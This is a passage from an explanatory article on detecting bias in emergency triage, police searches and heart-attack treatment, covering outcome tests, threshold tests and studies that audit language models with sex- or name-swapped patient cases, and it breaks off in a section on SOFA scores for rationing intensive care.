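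Adult records show a similar gap. Medical Xpress (2023) describes an analysis of 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments for five common complaints. For chest pain, the average triage level was 2.55 for White patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients. For nausea and vomiting, it was 2.90 for White patients and 2.97 for Black patients. Rating one in eight of these Hispanic patients, or one in fourteen of these Black patients, one level less urgent would produce gaps of about this size.

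Findings on care after triage are harder to interpret. In the adult study, physicians did more work for the groups that nurses had rated less urgent. For chest pain, they averaged 3.55 work units (a US billing measure of a physician's time and effort) for White patients, 4.13 for Hispanic patients and 4.32 for Black patients. Since levels 3 to 5 are supposed to reflect how many resources a patient will need, this looks like undertriage. In Boston, by contrast, physicians admitted Black children with level 2 less often than matched White children with the same level (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.80 to 0.93).

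If the Boston nurses had required Black children to be sicker before giving them level 2, the Black children at that level should have been sicker on average, and physicians should have admitted a larger share of them. The economists Anwar and Fang built a formal test for emergency departments on similar reasoning. But admission is also a human decision, so the Black children's lower admission rate could mean that the nurses applied no stricter threshold, or that they did and the physicians then applied a stricter threshold of their own.

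Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) judged triage levels in children's mental and behavioural emergencies by the care each child went on to receive. By this measure, nurses chose the wrong level in two-thirds of cases and undertriaged Black and Hispanic children more often than others, according to Lurie Children's *ER Triage for Children's Behavioral Health Too Often Wrong, Shows Bias* (2026). PECARN, a research network for paediatric emergency care, reports that children from Spanish-speaking families were also undertriaged more often. The measure is imperfect because staff who underestimate a child's needs at triage may then give that child too little care. But that error would hide undertriage, so it can't explain why the study found more of it in these groups.

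### The benefit of the doubt

In the Boston data, the racial gap in admissions was widest when a child's vital signs were normal and shrank as heart rate, breathing and oxygen levels became more abnormal. Coggan and colleagues think a clinician's impression of how a child looks may decide the borderline cases. Such impressions have less influence when the vital signs are alarming.

A nurse who is unsure about a child's condition can give the benefit of the doubt unequally in two ways. Suppose a White child and a Black child arrive with the same fever and normal vital signs, and the nurse's rule is to assign level 2 if the chance of a serious infection is at least 10%. She may find the White child's parents more convincing when they say he isn't himself, and so put his chance at 12% and the Black child's at 8%, which is an estimate gap. Or she might put both at 9% but assign only the White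 child level 2, just to be safe, which is a threshold gap.

### What the records leave out

The nurse may also have been right. Before any matching, the odds of admission for Black children in Boston were 0.44 times those for White children. Matching on facts about the patient, such as age, insurance and earlier diagnoses, raised the ratio to 0.56. Adding facts about the visit, such as the complaint and vital signs, raised it to 0.77. But this last step also matched children on their ESI level. If that level was itself biased, the matching removed part of the bias from the comparison, and 0.77 understates the full gap. The trend therefore doesn't show that better records would close the gap entirely.

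The groups may arrive with different illnesses. A specialist children's hospital treats both local children and children from far away, and those who travel far often have complicated conditions. Black children who lived near the hospital were more likely to be admitted than similar White children, while those who lived far away were less likely. A simple reluctance to admit Black children wouldn't produce this reversal. It would be easier to explain if Black and White families from far away came for different reasons, or with different referrals, in ways that the recorded complaint doesn't capture.

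Patients from different groups may also arrive at different stages of the same illness. A child on the first night of a fever and a child on the fourth can have the same temperature and heart rate. The nurse also sees signs that nobody enters in a database, such as whether a toddler is limp or playing with the blood pressure cuff. If these signs differ between groups on average, a nurse who responds to them correctly will give the groups different triage levels even when their recorded facts match. If she only imagines the difference, she is biased. The records look the same in both cases, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of the combined effect more precise.

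### The same case with different actors

To remove these differences, a researcher can show nurses a patient whose illness is fixed in advance. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), presented at the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine's meeting in May, did this with four cases on video. The researchers filmed each case three times, with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and showed each nurse one randomly chosen version. They took the correct level for each case from the ESI handbook, so the experiment, unlike an ordinary swap test, can show which of two different levels is wrong.

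Of 805 nurses invited from five emergency departments, 191 took part and assessed 721 cases. They undertriaged 18% of the White actors, 22% of the Black actors and 24% of the Hispanic actors. Chance could easily produce differences of this size (*P* = 0.48). After adjustment for the actor's sex and for variation between cases, nurses and hospitals, the odds of undertriage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic actors as for White actors (interval 1.002 to 2.82), and 1.53 times as high for Black actors as for White actors (interval 0.91 to 2.56).

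The result for Hispanic patients is barely statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after correction for the two comparisons. The estimates for the two groups are also too close to support the conclusion that nurses undertriage Hispanic patients but not Black patients. The experiment is compatible with little or no bias, and also with enough bias to explain much of the pattern in the records.

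The survey also asked how likely each patient was to need admission. The nurses thought that 49% of White actors and 48% of Black actors were very likely to need it, but only 37% of Hispanic actors (*P* = 0.02). This answer is perhaps more informative than a triage level because it is closer to an estimate, and it suggests that any undertriage of Hispanic patients begins with a lower estimate of how sick they are. There was no such drop for Black actors, so if their higher rate of undertriage is real, a threshold gap would be the more natural explanation. The data are too thin to establish that the higher rate is real or that a threshold gap explains it.

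Another weakness is that different actors played the three versions of a case, so the versions differed in more than race or ethnicity. With only four films per group, one actor who plays a symptom more calmly can noticeably change the result. About three-quarters of the invited nurses didn't respond, and those who did completed a survey without the time pressure of a crowded waiting room. That pressure might well make nurses rely more on first impressions, in which case the experiment would understate the bias.

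### Training a model to copy the nurses

In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used language models as stand-ins for triage nurses, because the nurses had already made their decisions. They fine-tuned four models (gave existing models further training) on triage records from Bordeaux University Hospital, then changed the patient's sex in the notes and checked whether the models assigned a different triage level. The models rated women's cases as less severe than those of men with the same clinical facts.

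Inserm's *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), a press release from the French medical research institute where some of the team work, reports that for women, about 5% of cases were rated less critical and 1.81% more critical. For men, 3.7% were rated more critical and 2.9% less critical. The net shift against women was therefore about three percentage points in the first comparison and just under one in the second.

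The team's second paper, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues' *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (2025), describes the method in more detail. The researchers started with 520,621 adult admissions and kept 144,888, after removing incomplete records, those from before 2016, and patients with conditions that only one sex can have. They also dropped level 1, because staff often take such patients straight to resuscitation without recording a level. (Bordeaux uses a French five-level scale that is more purely about urgency than the ESI.)

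The researchers then trained Mistral NeMo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on half of the records. It learned to predict the level the nurse had chosen from the patient's vital signs, complaint, history and notes, along with facts about the nurse. A second model rewrote the other half, changing "he" to "she", "husband" to "wife" and so on. The researchers gave it seven examples they had prepared by hand and instructed it to leave the clinical content alone. The trained Mistral NeMo then assigned a level to both versions of each of these records.

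Changing the patient's sex changed the triage level in 8.4% of records, but most of these changes cancelled out. When a man was changed to a woman, 4.9% of records moved to a less urgent level and 3.6% to a more urgent one. When a woman was changed to a man, the figures were 3.8% and 4.6%. Across all pairs, the net shift against women was 1.1% (interval 0.89% to 1.29%).

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, 2.1%, which others have repeated. It adds the net shifts in the two directions, 1.3% and 0.8%. But turning men into women and turning women into men measure the same difference, so the two shifts should be averaged. Guerra-Adames and colleagues warn in their methods section that adding them counts the contrast twice. Averaging lowers the paper's estimate for France from more than 200,000 lower-urgency assignments a year to about 110,000. They stress that even this is not a count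 of harmed patients.

The researchers repeated the exercise on 76,432 admissions to a Boston hospital, taken from the public MIMIC-IV collection. The flip rate there was 28%, and the same averaging gives a net shift against women of about 2.2%. The Boston notes are discharge notes, written after the visit and then stripped of sections a triage nurse could not have seen. They therefore treat this as a test of whether the method works elsewhere, not as a second measurement of the same bias.

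### From the copy back to the nurses

When a model trained on nurses' triage levels shows a difference between patient groups, that difference is evidence about the nurses only if the model copies them faithfully and the difference didn't come from somewhere else. In Boston, the model's level was within one step of the nurse's for 99.2% of patients, but answering "level 2" every time would have scored 99.6%, because nearly all of these patients were at level 1, 2 or 3. A better measure is the weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.603. The researchers describe the model's agreement with the nurses as comparable to the agreement reported between human raters.

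A model trained on nurses' triage levels can agree with nurses about as well as they agree with each other and still get a one-percent effect wrong. It also exaggerates some differences and erases others, because it always gives the level it considers most likely. Suppose that, for a certain kind of note, nurses choose level 3 for 90% of men and 80% of women, and level 4 for the rest. The model will give everyone level 3, so swapping the patient's sex in the note will show no difference. If nurses instead chose level 3 for 51% of men and 49% of women, the model would give every man level 3 and every woman level 4. The net shift of 1.1% therefore measures the model's bias, and the nurses' own bias could be larger or smaller.

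The rewriting may also have had an effect of its own. To check, the researchers deleted the field that records the patient's sex and changed only the wording of the notes. The copy then moved towards more urgent levels in both swaps, by a net 10.3 points when men became women and 12.3 points when women became men. A bias against one sex should push the two swaps in opposite directions, so it is more likely that something about the rewritten text made patients seem sicker. In the main test, which kept the sex field, the two swaps had nearly equal and opposite effects, so the rewriting probably contributed little there, though an effect of one point is uncomfortably small next to a side effect of ten.

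Mistral NeMo might also have been biased before it was trained on hospital records, because its earlier training included a great deal of text about men and women. To check this, the researchers trained a smaller model from scratch on the Bordeaux records alone. In this model, moves to a less urgent level were 1.0 point more common when patients were changed from men to women than the reverse, almost the same as the 1.1 points for Mistral NeMo. The corresponding gap for moves to a more urgent level was 0.4 points, with an interval that reached zero, compared with 1.0 for Mistral NeMo. Some of the effect may therefore come from Mistral NeMo's earlier training, but much of it also appears in a model without that training. This check can't rule out a problem with the rewriting, because both models were given the same rewritten notes.

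The method's most serious difficulty comes from the records. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that differences in how ill men and women are on average can't explain their result, because each comparison involves two versions of the same case. The test does work this way, but the model was trained on records of different patients. Suppose that nurses ignore sex but give a more urgent level to anyone who looks grey and sweaty, which they rarely write down. If more men than women with the same note look like that, more of those men will have an urgent level. The model is given only the note and the patient's sex, so it learns to treat being male as a sign of urgency. Changing the sex will then change the level it predicts, even though the nurses ignored sex.

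The best evidence against this explanation is that the effect was strongest in records from female nurses and close to zero in records from male nurses. A grey, sweaty patient should look that way to any nurse, so unrecorded signs alone would not easily produce this pattern. But male nurses handled only 15,095 of the 68,359 records in the comparison, so their result is less precise. The first study also found more bias with female nurses. It found less bias with experienced nurses and more when patients reported severe pain. The pain result would fit the suspicion that clinicians discount women's reports of pain. Both studies used records from the same hospital, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be from two separate hospitals.

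Guerra-Adames and colleagues don't claim to have shown bias at the bedside. They propose that clinicians triage original and sex-swapped notes without knowing which is which. This would test real people instead of a model trained on nurses' triage levels. It would also remove the problem of unrecorded signs, since the clinicians would have only the note.

### What a trained model passes on

If a hospital triaged patients with such a model, the reason for its bias would make little difference to them. A woman would sometimes get a less urgent level than a man with the same note, whether the model had learned this from prejudiced nurses or from signs that nurses saw but didn't record. In the second case the model would arguably be worse than the nurses, because it would apply to every woman a difference that the nurses had noticed in particular patients.

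Disparities in triage levels can also carry over into software that uses those levels. Coggan and colleagues trained a model on the Boston children's records to predict admission, and the ESI level was among the inputs that most influenced its predictions. A non-urgent level lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, while an urgent level raised it more for White children. Black children were already more likely to have a non-urgent level, so the model compounded their disadvantage. The model predicted physicians' admission decisions well, but those decisions don't necessarily reflect which children needed a bed.

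Removing patients' sex from the records before training may reduce a model's bias. Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on the MIMIC-IV records after deleting the sex field and replacing gendered words with neutral ones. The average difference between the levels it gave to men and women fell from 0.033 to 0.0005, and its agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.627. The researchers haven't tried this on the Bordeaux records. Removing sex would also leave any bias in how the notes are worded. If nurses write that men "have" chest pain but that women "report" it, a model can learn to rate patients who "report" pain as less urgent, even when the records don't give their sex.

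## Outcome tests and threshold tests

Records of loans and police searches, like hospital records, show decisions and often outcomes, but seldom the estimates and thresholds behind them. Economists and statisticians have spent decades developing ways to infer a double standard from such records. Most of their tests compare how often each group receives a given decision, how often that decision proves right, or both.

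### Comparing decision rates

The benchmark test compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, after adjusting for relevant differences between the groups. The UCLA study of broken bones and the matched comparison of children in Boston were both benchmark tests. The test's main weakness is omitted-variable bias, which arises here when nurses see signs that nobody records.

Adjusting for more variables does not always help. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) discusses the opposite error, included-variable bias. In its example, the Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma for promotion, although the diploma had little to do with the work. An analyst who adjusted for diplomas would have found a smaller racial gap, but only because the adjustment removed the effect of the disputed requirement. In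 triage, suppose nurses give insured patients more urgent levels. Adjusting for insurance would then hide part of any racial gap this habit produces, even though being uninsured doesn't make a fever less dangerous.

Jung and colleagues propose estimating each person's risk from all recorded information, including their group, and then comparing decisions about people with the same estimated risk. Insurance then affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts illness. They also calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York and found larger racial gaps in searches for weapons than a standard regression with all the recorded variables did.

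This comparison uses the analyst's estimate of risk, though, not the decision-maker's. If a hospital admits a smaller share of Black patients than of White patients with an estimated 30% risk, its physicians may have underestimated the Black patients' risk or required a higher risk before admitting them.

### Becker's outcome test

Gary Becker, who described prejudice as a higher threshold, also proposed a test for it that doesn't require knowing everything the decision-maker saw. If a bank lends to Black applicants only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, its Black borrowers should repay their loans more often than its white borrowers. The comparison of admission rates among Boston children assigned level 2 relied on the same reasoning.

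The outcome test can mislead because it averages over everyone above the threshold, while moving the threshold slightly would affect only patients close to it. Suppose a hospital treats any patient with at least a 30% risk of serious illness, whatever the patient's group. Half of the treated patients in group A have a 35% risk and half have a 75% risk, while all of the treated patients in group B have a 35% risk. Serious illness is then found in 55% of the treated A patients and 35% of the treated B patients. The outcome test would suggest that A patients must be sicker to get treatment, although the hospital used one threshold for everyone. The difference comes entirely from the A patients with a 75% risk, who would be treated under any sensible threshold.

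This problem is called infra-marginality, because the patients who distort the comparison are well inside the margin. It can also reverse the apparent direction of a real bias. Suppose the hospital raises its threshold for B to 50%, and all the B patients it still treats have a risk of 52%. Serious illness is then found in 52% of them, which is still below the 55% in group A. The outcome test would again suggest that the hospital is stricter with A, when it is much stricter with B.

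Combining the decision rate with the outcome rate does not solve the problem in general. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) construct two situations that produce identical police records. In both, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of the searches of blue drivers. In the first situation, officers search red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30%, and blue drivers when it is at least 35%. In the second, the threshold is still 30% for red drivers but 25% for blue drivers, so blue drivers are now the ones searched on less evidence.

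Blue drivers' risks vary more in the second situation. Many are below even the lower threshold, so officers don't search them, and many others are high, which raises the share of searches that succeed. An analyst therefore needs to know how risk is distributed in each group to infer the thresholds from the two rates.

### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test tries to infer the risk distributions and the thresholds together. For every traffic stop, it uses four facts: the driver's race, the police department, whether officers searched, and whether they found anything. The statistical model behind the test assumes that an officer sees enough to judge the driver's chance *p* of carrying contraband, and searches if *p* reaches a threshold *t* for drivers of that race in that department. A search then succeeds with probability *p*. This gives two equations for each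 race in each department:

search rate = probability that *p* ≥ *t*

success rate = average of *p* among drivers with *p* ≥ *t*

Each combination of race and department has three unknowns: the average risk, the spread of risk, and the threshold. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns but only 800 observed rates. The model reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that each race has one adjustment to average risk that applies in every department, and each department has one that applies to every race. It treats the spread of risk the same way. This leaves 206 unknowns for the risk distributions and 400 thresholds, a total of 606, which is fewer than the 800 observed rates. The thresholds can still differ freely between races and departments, although the model pulls poorly measured ones towards the average for the same race.

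The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. A lower threshold for searching a group means worse treatment, because a search is a burden rather than a benefit like a hospital bed.

| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Inferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
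| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

All three tests suggest discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers across the state. The outcome test also suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, because searches of Asian drivers found contraband less often than searches of white drivers. But officers also searched Asian drivers less often, and the inferred threshold for searching them is close to that for white drivers. In 42 of the 100 departments, the benchmark and outcome tests gave conflicting results for Black drivers.

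In Raleigh, which was one of these, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. The outcome test therefore indicated bias against white drivers. The threshold test instead indicated bias against Black drivers, with an estimated search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Under this model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because they included a group of high-risk drivers whom officers would have searched under either threshold.

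Nobody knows the thresholds that Raleigh's officers used, so the case for preferring the threshold test there is indirect. Simoiu and colleagues point out that a bias against white drivers would conflict with earlier research on traffic stops, but agreement with earlier research is a weak argument for a new test of the same question. Their better evidence is that stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the sight of suspected contraband. These searches succeed 52% of the time, so they could account for the high-risk group that the test inferred.

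The statewide gap also remained when the researchers analysed each year, time of day, age group and sex separately, and in simulated data where the threshold varied randomly from one stop to the next. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the test correctly found little difference. When they counted only searches for which officers recorded probable cause, the thresholds changed a great deal, to 40% for white drivers, 8% for Black drivers and 21% for Hispanic drivers, but were still much lower for both minority groups. The finding that a gap exists therefore seems more reliable than the exact figures.

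The test still depends on the assumed form of the risk distributions. Jung and colleagues, who include two of its three inventors, acknowledge that the data alone do not determine its result. Applying the test to hospitals would mean assuming that racial differences in risk follow the same pattern at every hospital. That assumption could easily be wrong if one hospital mainly treats local patients and another takes complicated referrals from far away.

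Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, made the test much faster by changing the distribution of risk. The original used beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that are slow to compute with in this setting. The new version assumes that people with and without contraband give off signals that follow two bell curves of equal width. Its risk distribution depends only on the share of people who carry contraband, *φ*, and the distance between the two curves, *δ*, measured in standard deviations. A person with signal *x* then has this risk:

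*p* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *φ*)/*φ*) × exp(−*δx* + *δ*²/2))

In triage, *δ* describes how easily a nurse can tell sick patients from healthy ones. Suppose that 10% of patients are seriously ill and *δ* is 2. A patient whose signs are halfway between the healthy average and the sick average has a 10% risk of being seriously ill, and a patient whose signs match the sick average (*x* = 2) has a risk of about 45%. If the signs are less informative, with a *δ* of 1, a patient with the same signs as the second one has a risk of about 33%.

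Pierson and colleagues tried the method on 2.7 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. They ran it almost 100 times in less than a day, which would have taken about two months with the original method. Analysts need this speed because they have to rerun such a model many times to learn whether its conclusions depend on a particular choice. They must still assume a form for the distributions.

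### Combining the two simple tests

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, show that an analyst can often avoid estimating the distributions at all. Their robust test uses only the unadjusted decision rate and the outcome rate. In a hospital, it would conclude that physicians use a higher threshold for group B if two things are true:

1. The hospital treats a smaller share of B patients than of A patients.
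2. Serious illness turns up more often among the treated B patients.

If the hospital treats more B patients than A patients, and the B patients it treats are less often ill than the A patients it treats, the test indicates that the hospital has a higher threshold for A. If only one of these conditions is true, the test is inconclusive.

This rule is reliable under the monotone likelihood ratio property, which requires that the share of patients who belong to group B only rise, or only fall, as risk increases. One group is then consistently riskier than the other.

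Both conditions can hold only if the threshold for B is higher than the threshold for A. Suppose it is no higher. If B is the riskier group, at least as many of its patients will be above the threshold, so the first condition fails. If B is the less risky group, its treated patients will be ill no more often than A's, so the second condition fails.

The earlier example with the 30% threshold shows how the rule can work or fail. Assume the two groups are the same size and all untreated patients have a 5% risk. If the hospital treats 60% of A patients and 30% of B patients, the share of patients who belong to A rises with risk, from 36% at the lowest level to 50% and then 100%, so the required condition holds. Treated A patients are ill more often, but the hospital also treats A patients more often, so the robust test is correctly inconclusive. Now suppose the hospital treats 30% of A patients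 and 40% of B patients. The share who belong to A falls from 54% at the lowest level to 27% at the next, then rises to 100% at the highest. The condition no longer holds, and the test result wrongly indicates that the hospital is stricter with A.

Gaebler and Goel checked the condition in data on loan defaults, law students' bar exams, reoffending and police searches. It held approximately in all of them, and in simulations based on the same data the robust test was nearly always right when it was conclusive. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 law enforcement agencies in California. It suggested discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

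None of those four checks used hospital data, and the condition may not hold in medicine. It tends to fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in another. In the Institute of Medicine's example, a doctor follows a white patient's account more easily than a Latino patient's. The doctor can then separate sick white patients from healthy ones fairly well, but sees most Latino patients as medium risk.

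### A threshold that includes mistakes

All of these tests measure the true risk at which a decision-maker starts to act, which is *t* + *d*, the threshold plus any underestimate of the group's risk. The name "threshold test" is therefore slightly misleading. Suppose North Carolina's officers had searched any driver they thought at least 15% likely to be carrying contraband, but had overestimated the risk of Black drivers by eight percentage points. They would have started searching Black drivers at a true risk of 7%, and the test would have given a threshold of 7%.

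Simoiu and colleagues interpret a lower threshold as what economists call taste-based discrimination. Their model assumes that officers' estimates are right on average for each group. They note that random errors in an officer's estimates are equivalent to variation in the threshold. A consistent error for one group is equivalent to a different threshold for that group. So the tests can provide evidence of a double standard in practice, but they cannot show whether correcting the decision-maker's estimates would remove it.

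### Heart attacks and return visits

The best-developed medical application concerns heart attacks. In *Identifying Provider Prejudice in Healthcare*, Chandra and Staiger (2010) studied reperfusion, the reopening of a blocked artery, within 12 hours of a heart attack. They used the charts of more than 200,000 patients admitted to American hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In over 90% of cases, the treatment was a clot-dissolving drug. Women were 4.5 percentage points less likely than men to receive reperfusion, and Black patients were 6.1 points less likely than white patients. Adjusting for the details in the charts closed the gap between women and men, but not the gap between Black and white patients.

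The right criterion here is the benefit of treatment rather than the severity of the illness, because a very sick patient may gain much less from a drug than a less sick one. Chandra and Staiger imagine a prejudiced physician who treats most patients if treatment would prolong life by at least three months, but requires five months for minority patients. The minority patients who are treated should then benefit more than other treated patients.

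Patients whom almost any physician would treat tend to benefit most, and more of those patients were white or male. A simple average would therefore show a larger benefit for white and male patients even if physicians were unprejudiced. To avoid this problem, called infra-marginality, the study compared patients who were equally likely to receive the treatment.

Before this correction, treatment raised men's chance of surviving 30 days by 3.4 percentage points and women's by 2.0. The benefit for Black patients was 2.6 points smaller than for white patients. After the correction, the differences shrank and were no longer statistically significant, but women and Black patients still benefited slightly less. Prejudice would predict that they benefited more, and Chandra and Staiger conclude that the data do not support that explanation. Their corrected comparison of men and women gave an average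 benefit of 1.9 points, the same figure that nine randomized trials of clot-dissolving drugs had found. This agreement is some reassurance that unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients did not distort the result badly.

In their model, a physician who underestimates a group's benefit looks the same as one who requires more benefit from that group. They count both as forms of prejudice, so the negative result is evidence against a combined effect. It doesn't rule out the two canceling each other out.

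The result also depends on physicians knowing roughly as much about one group as the other. If they examine women less carefully, they can't pick out the women who would benefit most. The average benefit among treated women will then be lower, which can hide a higher threshold. Chandra and Staiger checked for this by comparing the benefit to patients most and least likely to be treated. If physicians were ranking women poorly, this difference should have been small among women. It was larger for women than for men, so poor ranking is an unlikely explanation.

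Even if physicians weren't prejudiced, Black patients may not have had an equal chance of treatment. In these charts, 54% of white patients but 43% of Black patients had arrived within six hours of the start of chest pain, and the treatment works less well after a delay. If physicians can't tell exactly how long a patient has waited, they may reasonably expect a smaller benefit for Black patients on average. A Black patient who came quickly could then go untreated because other Black patients had waited for an ambulance. For women, the researchers suspect a biological reason. Treatment was associated with more deaths among women in the first three days, possibly from strokes, which clot-dissolving drugs can cause.

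The other application is closer to triage. *Testing for the Role of Prejudice in Emergency Departments Using Bounceback Rates* (Anwar and Fang, 2012) studied patients in California and New Jersey whom emergency physicians had sent home after diagnostic tests. A "bounceback" is a return to an emergency department within 72 hours. If physicians discharge Black patients too readily, more of those patients should still be seriously ill when they leave, and more should come back. Anwar and Fang found no evidence of prejudice against Black patients.

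However, return visits are an uncertain measure of illness. Patients without a regular doctor may come back for a check that others would get at a clinic, which would make physicians look more biased against their group. Patients who felt dismissed the first time may stay home even if they get worse, which would make physicians look less biased. The study also includes only patients who received tests, so if physicians were less willing to order tests for Black patients, this comparison would not directly show it.

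A more general objection is that all outcome-based tests work best when risk or benefit is the only factor besides group that affects a decision. Simoiu and colleagues give the example of officers who search more readily at night. If Black drivers are on the road more at night, they will face a lower average threshold even though the officers ignore race. Similarly, a physician might admit patients who live alone at a 10% risk and everyone else at 20%. If more B patients live alone, the admitted B patients will be less sick on average, and the physician will seem to favour B. This could also hide a real bias against B patients, because the two effects would shift the average in opposite directions.

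### Finding a model's switching point

Many of these difficulties arise because physicians see different patients from each group, decide once, and rarely write down their estimates. An auditor can present the same patient to a language model as a member of either group, as often as necessary, and ask for both the estimate and the decision. The clinical facts are then identical for both groups, so infra-marginality does not arise. The auditor can also gradually increase the severity of the patient's illness to find the model's switching point, the severity at which its action changes.

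A practical version starts with one case and one clinical fact that should affect urgency. Suppose the patient has a chest infection, and the auditor raises the breathing rate from 18 to 30 breaths a minute in steps of two. At each step, there is one version with a name common in country A and one with a name common in country B. The auditor asks the model for the patient's risk of serious deterioration within a day, as a percentage. In a separate conversation, the auditor asks whether to send the patient to the emergency room or book a clinic appointment. Separate conversations matter because a model that has just written down a risk may choose an action to match it. The auditor repeats each question many times, since a model can answer the same question differently. (A later section covers how many cases and repetitions an audit needs.)

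The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Breaths per minute | Estimated risk, A | Sent to emergency room, A | Estimated risk, B | Sent to emergency room, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 15% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 22 | 20% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| 24 | 25% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 26 | 30% | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 28 | 35% | 95% | 30% | 50% |
| 30 | 40% | 100% | 35% | 80% |

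The switching point is the breathing rate at which the model sends the patient to the emergency room half the time. It is 24 breaths a minute for patient A and 28 for patient B, so B has to take four more breaths a minute to get the same decision.

At every breathing rate, the model's risk estimate for B is five points lower than for A, which is an estimate gap. The model starts sending A to the emergency room when its estimate reaches 25%, but B only at 30%, which is a threshold gap of five points. If it had used 25% for B too, it would have started sending B there at 26 breaths. The estimate gap therefore accounts for two of the four extra breaths, and the threshold gap for the other two.

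In an ordinary swap test with a single version of this case, the same bias would look larger or smaller depending on the breathing rate chosen. At 18 breaths a minute, the model sends neither patient to the emergency room. At 26, it sends A in 80% of conversations and B in 20%, a difference of 60 percentage points. At 30, the difference is 20 points. The auditor can see the full size of the bias only by testing across the range in which the decision changes.

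Gaebler and Goel's mathematics includes a convenient description of such results. A risk-decision curve gives the share of patients in a group who get a decision at each level of risk, and the breathing rate can take the place of risk here. One common form is

probability of action = 1 / (1 + exp(*λ*(*s* − *u*)))

where *u* is the severity, *s* is the switching point, and *λ* is how sharply the decision changes around it. Fitting the curve to all the answers is more reliable than reading the switching point from one row. It also shows whether *λ* differs by group. If it does, the curves cross, and the model may be more willing to send B at low severity but less willing at high severity. A single switching point for each group would then give an incomplete picture.

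Asking a model directly what risk should send a patient to the emergency room yields its stated threshold, much as when a user asked GPT-3.5 about a Black man's pain score. The model may give one number for everybody and still refer patients from different groups there at different levels of risk.

### Limits of the procedure

If a model does not base its decision on the estimate it reports, the difference of four breaths is still real, because it depends only on the decisions, but splitting it into an estimate gap and a threshold gap is unreliable.

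The auditor can partly check this by making the patient sicker in a second way, such as lowering the blood pressure while keeping the breathing rate the same. If the model compares its estimate with a threshold, its decision for patient A should switch at an estimate of about 25% in this series too. If the decision switches at 25% in one series and 45% in the other, the reported estimate is probably not what determines it. Agreement between the series would make the division into estimate and threshold more credible but would not prove it.

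Changing one fact at a time can also produce unrealistic charts. A patient who breathes 30 times a minute usually has other signs of illness, and a model may treat a chart without them as a mistake. Changing several signs together is more realistic, but a clinician then has to confirm that each step describes a sicker patient.

To learn whether the estimate for A or for B is closer to the truth, the auditor needs records of real patients. An auditor can run a model on the records of past patients and see what happened even to those the model would have turned away. Police searches don't allow this check, because nobody learns what was in a car that officers didn't search.

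But those outcomes depend on the care the patients received. Suppose that A and B patients with a certain infection have the same 40% risk of dying without treatment, and that treatment halves it. If a hospital treated 80 of 100 A patients and only 20 of 100 B patients, 24 A patients and 36 B patients would die. A model that correctly gave everyone a 40% risk without treatment would seem to overestimate the risk for A much more than for B. If the auditor instead used hospital admission as the sign of serious illness, the error would be reversed. A hospital that neglected B patients would have admitted fewer of them, so they would look healthier than they were.

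## Severity scores for rationing intensive care

In the spring of 2020, American states and hospitals feared running out of ventilators and intensive-care beds. They wrote or revised rules, called crisis standards of care, for deciding who would get them first. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports that all the American standards replaced first come, first served with priority for the patients most likely to survive. Most used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to compare patients' chances.

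A score makes the estimate open to checking, because anyone can recompute it from the chart. Race is not an input to SOFA, so a swap test that changed only the patient's race would find no difference. But the score can still be less accurate for one group than for another.

Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, an article by a critical care physician for a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, noted during the pandemic that no hospital had yet had to use its rationing standards. The studies below therefore apply the scores to patients in hospitals that did not have to ration, where the records show what happened to patients who were treated but whom a rule would have refused.

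### From organ failure to a place in the queue

SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, based on blood oxygen, blood pressure, platelets (which help blood clot), bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble), creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and level of consciousness. The total runs from 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* that experts designed SOFA to describe the severity of sepsis, not to predict deaths.

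The crisis standards grouped the scores into priority bands. Miller and colleagues examined three widely imitated systems:

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
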